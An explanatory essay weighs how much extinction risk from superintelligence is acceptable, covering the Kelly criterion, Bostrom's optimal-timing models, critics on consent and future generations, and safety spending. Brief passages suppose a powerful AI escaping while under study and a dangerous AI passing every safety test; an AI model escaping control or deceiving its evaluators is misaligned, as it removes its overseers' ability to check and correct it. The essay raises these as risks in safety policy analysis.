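Scott Alexander has a different reason for turning down a bet on AI that looks favourable. It comes from the Kelly criterion, a rule for what share of their money gamblers should stake on each bet in a series. Suppose a casino pays even money on a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. A gambler who bets everything on heads ten times in a row ends up with about 58 times the starting sum on average. But that average comes entirely from a 6% chance of winning all ten bets, and the other 94% of the time the gambler ends up with nothing. Under the Kelly criterion, the gambler would stake half their current money each time. A gambler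 who does this can't go bankrupt and has a better than even chance of finishing with at least six times the starting sum.

Alexander thinks that technology has been an excellent bet overall and that people have often done harm by being too cautious, for instance about nuclear power. But he argues that nobody should stake everything on a single bet, even an excellent one, and that developing a technology that could destroy the world means staking everything. Society can make up for heavy losses from an ordinary invention with the benefits of later ones, but it could not recover from extinction.

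The rule is hard to apply literally to a civilisation. It is the best policy for someone whose wellbeing rises with the logarithm of wealth. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no benefit could justify even a one-in-a-trillion chance of total ruin. Refusing AI wouldn't satisfy the rule either, since a nuclear war or an engineered plague might destroy a civilisation that refused it. At the other extreme, a gambler who valued every dollar equally should stake everything each time.

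Still, a risk that looks worth taking once may be terrible to take repeatedly. A civilisation that accepted every gamble with a 5% risk of extinction would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten of them and an 8% chance of surviving fifty. Gamblers can also learn from small bets, and AI developers can similarly release a modest system before a powerful one, but this protects people only if the modest system's behaviour predicts the powerful one's.

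### Bostrom's case for people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, and without radical medical advances nearly everyone alive now will be dead within a century. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that refusing to build superintelligence is therefore a gamble too. He considers only what would be best for people who already exist.

His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, it keeps their yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. If the probability of disaster is x, launching superintelligence gives people an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%.

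The limit is so high because the assumed benefit is enormous. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Many people also care more about the next few decades than about the year 3000, and applying a discount rate of 3% a year to the 1,400-year lifespan lowers the limit to about 44%. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good as life now, the limit would rise to about 72%.

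Bostrom also allows for diminishing returns to extra years of life. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, even with $10,000 added to the prize. He warns against treating the simple model's 97% as an acceptable risk, since it is only the level below which launching would raise life expectancy. But under his fuller models, launching is still the better choice in many cases where the risk is considerable.

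One reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* showed how odd the simple model is by using a footnote that allows the probability of disaster to stand for the share of people who would die. The model then gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to a plan that certainly kills 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the plan appalling, yet the gamble seems worse because the plan leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom answered that his later models include factors the simple one omits, and that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress. He added that people who value equality might object to such unequal results.

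### Consent and other ways to save lives

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper measures people's wellbeing and mostly ignores what they want. He expects that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

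In the forum discussion, Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the risks. He added that he was examining one moral view, which he would not endorse all things considered. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but a surgeon operates on one patient who has agreed, while a failed launch would kill billions of people who had not, including children who could safely have waited.

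In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call "now or never" a false choice. They would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own, but they want people to take the time to do it safely. Meanwhile, gene therapy, cancer vaccines and AI designed for narrow medical tasks could help people who are ill now. They also recommend preserving the brains of people who die, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. They add that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in danger for a possible cure.

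Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence built in a hurry would kill the same people it was supposed to save, so in their view a delay would lose almost nothing. That wouldn't be true for someone who put the risk at 5%. But their point about medicine matters at any level of risk, because every other way of keeping people alive means fewer deaths during a delay. Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing could delay the best launch date considerably. In one of his scenarios, the risk starts at 50% and the best pause before launch is 1.3 years. If ordinary medicine had already cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or almost 15 years for someone who discounted the future at 1.5% a year instead of 3%.

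### The value and cost of waiting

Information is valuable before a launch because people can delay a launch and change their minds later, but they can't reverse an extinction. In the example with equal 5% chances, suppose a test could reveal whether the AI would be fatal. Anyone who saw a bad result would cancel the project and keep wellbeing at 100.

| Wellbeing if AI goes very well | Expected change without the test | Expected change with the test |
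|---|---|---|
| 130 | −3.5 | +1.5 |
| 200 | 0 | +5 |
| 1,000 | +40 | +45 |

With a limit of 130, the project is worthwhile only with the test. With a limit of 1,000, it is worthwhile even without the test, but people should still wait for the result if the delay loses less than 5 points. A test that missed half of the fatal cases would add only 2.5 points, and one that a dangerous AI could always pass would add nothing.

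If superintelligence would end most deaths, about 62 million lives would be lost in each year without it. Bostrom's timing model compares this loss with the progress that safety researchers make in the meantime. An average person in the model has a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and safety research cuts it by a tenth every year, the first year of waiting removes about 5 percentage points of risk. Deaths during that year offset only about 1.25 points of this gain, because anyone who dies while waiting would have had a 50% chance of dying in the launch anyway. As the risk falls, each further year of research removes less of it. After 9.4 years, the risk is about 19%, the gain and loss from another year are both about 2 points, and launching becomes the better choice in the model.

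*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates that the best delay is only about eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and that launching immediately is best if it starts at 5%. An early launch is also often best when research is very slow, because people would die while waiting for little improvement in safety. If research were fast enough to cut the risk by 90% a year, a starting risk of 50% would justify waiting only 1.7 years.

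The average combines people whose interests conflict. An 85-year-old with a 10% annual chance of dying has four times as much to lose from a year's delay as the average person in the model, while a healthy child has very little to lose. Bostrom observes that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more reason to want an early launch. He argues that giving extra weight to the worse off would therefore shorten the best delay.

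He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before releasing it. This works only if people can study the system without letting it escape, and are willing to stop when they have the strongest commercial reasons to continue.

Bostrom also models safety tests. A system with a 20% risk of causing disaster has a 20% chance of failing each test, so a pass is only weak evidence that it is safe. In a scenario where the technology arrives in five years, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to about 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, good results allow people to launch about two years sooner on average, at a slightly higher risk. With testing, the best launch date depends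 on the results.

These figures rely on the principle of indifference, because Bostrom treats seven levels of initial risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. This makes the average risk 50%, but different levels would have given a different average.

A pause can also fail. Bostrom worries that one might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Work might move to secret military projects or to less careful countries, or a temporary ban might become permanent. A reader of the paper replied that several of these describe a pause that didn't happen, not harms from a successful one. That is true, but governments can't assume that a policy will work as they intend.

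### Counting future generations

Bostrom's limit of 97% depends heavily on leaving out people who don't exist yet. Suppose 8 billion people are alive, with 40 years left each, and superintelligence would give each of them 1,400 years. Now add future people who, unless humanity dies out, would live for 80 years each whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. The highest risk at which a launch still increases the expected total years lived is then much lower.

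| Future people included | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 800 billion | 14% |
| 8 trillion | 1.7% |

Future people would lose a great deal from extinction and, in this calculation, gain nothing from a launch. If superintelligence also made their lives longer or better, or protected them from other disasters, the acceptable risk would rise again. For instance, if it doubled the value of every future life and the only alternative was never to build it, even a planner who counted trillions of future people would accept a risk of nearly 50%.

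But people can also wait, and future generations give them a strong reason to. Delay is bad for people alive now mainly because they may die before the launch, while for humanity as a whole the main danger is that something else might wipe it out first. Suppose the yearly chance of that is 0.1% and a successful launch would remove it. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, humanity has the best chance of surviving if it launches in about 29 years, when the risk from AI is about 0.9%. In Bostrom's model, the best date for the average person was eight months away.

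Even a modest concern for later generations greatly lengthens the best delay. Another reader reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for everyone who comes after them. In the same case, with a 20% risk and 10% progress a year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%.

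The calculations in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggest that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher one. Safer methods of building AI might then tempt them to launch sooner, so spreading those methods would not always reduce the risk of extinction.

One way to be cautious without stopping or delaying AI is to spend more on making it safe, and the case for doing so is strong even if people ignore future generations. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP, mostly through reduced economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones (2025) compares this with AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, because many experts think the danger from AI over the next decade is at least as large.

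American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones calculates that if the danger is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how much of the risk it removes. Removing only half of the risk would be worth half as much. In most of the cases his model covers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future people are given no weight.

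Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general, including nuclear wars and pandemics. They argue that giving full weight to future generations would require people today to make extreme sacrifices for small reductions in risk, which democratic governments can't ask of their citizens. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't require such sacrifices, but it still implies that governments should spend much more than they do on preventing catastrophes.
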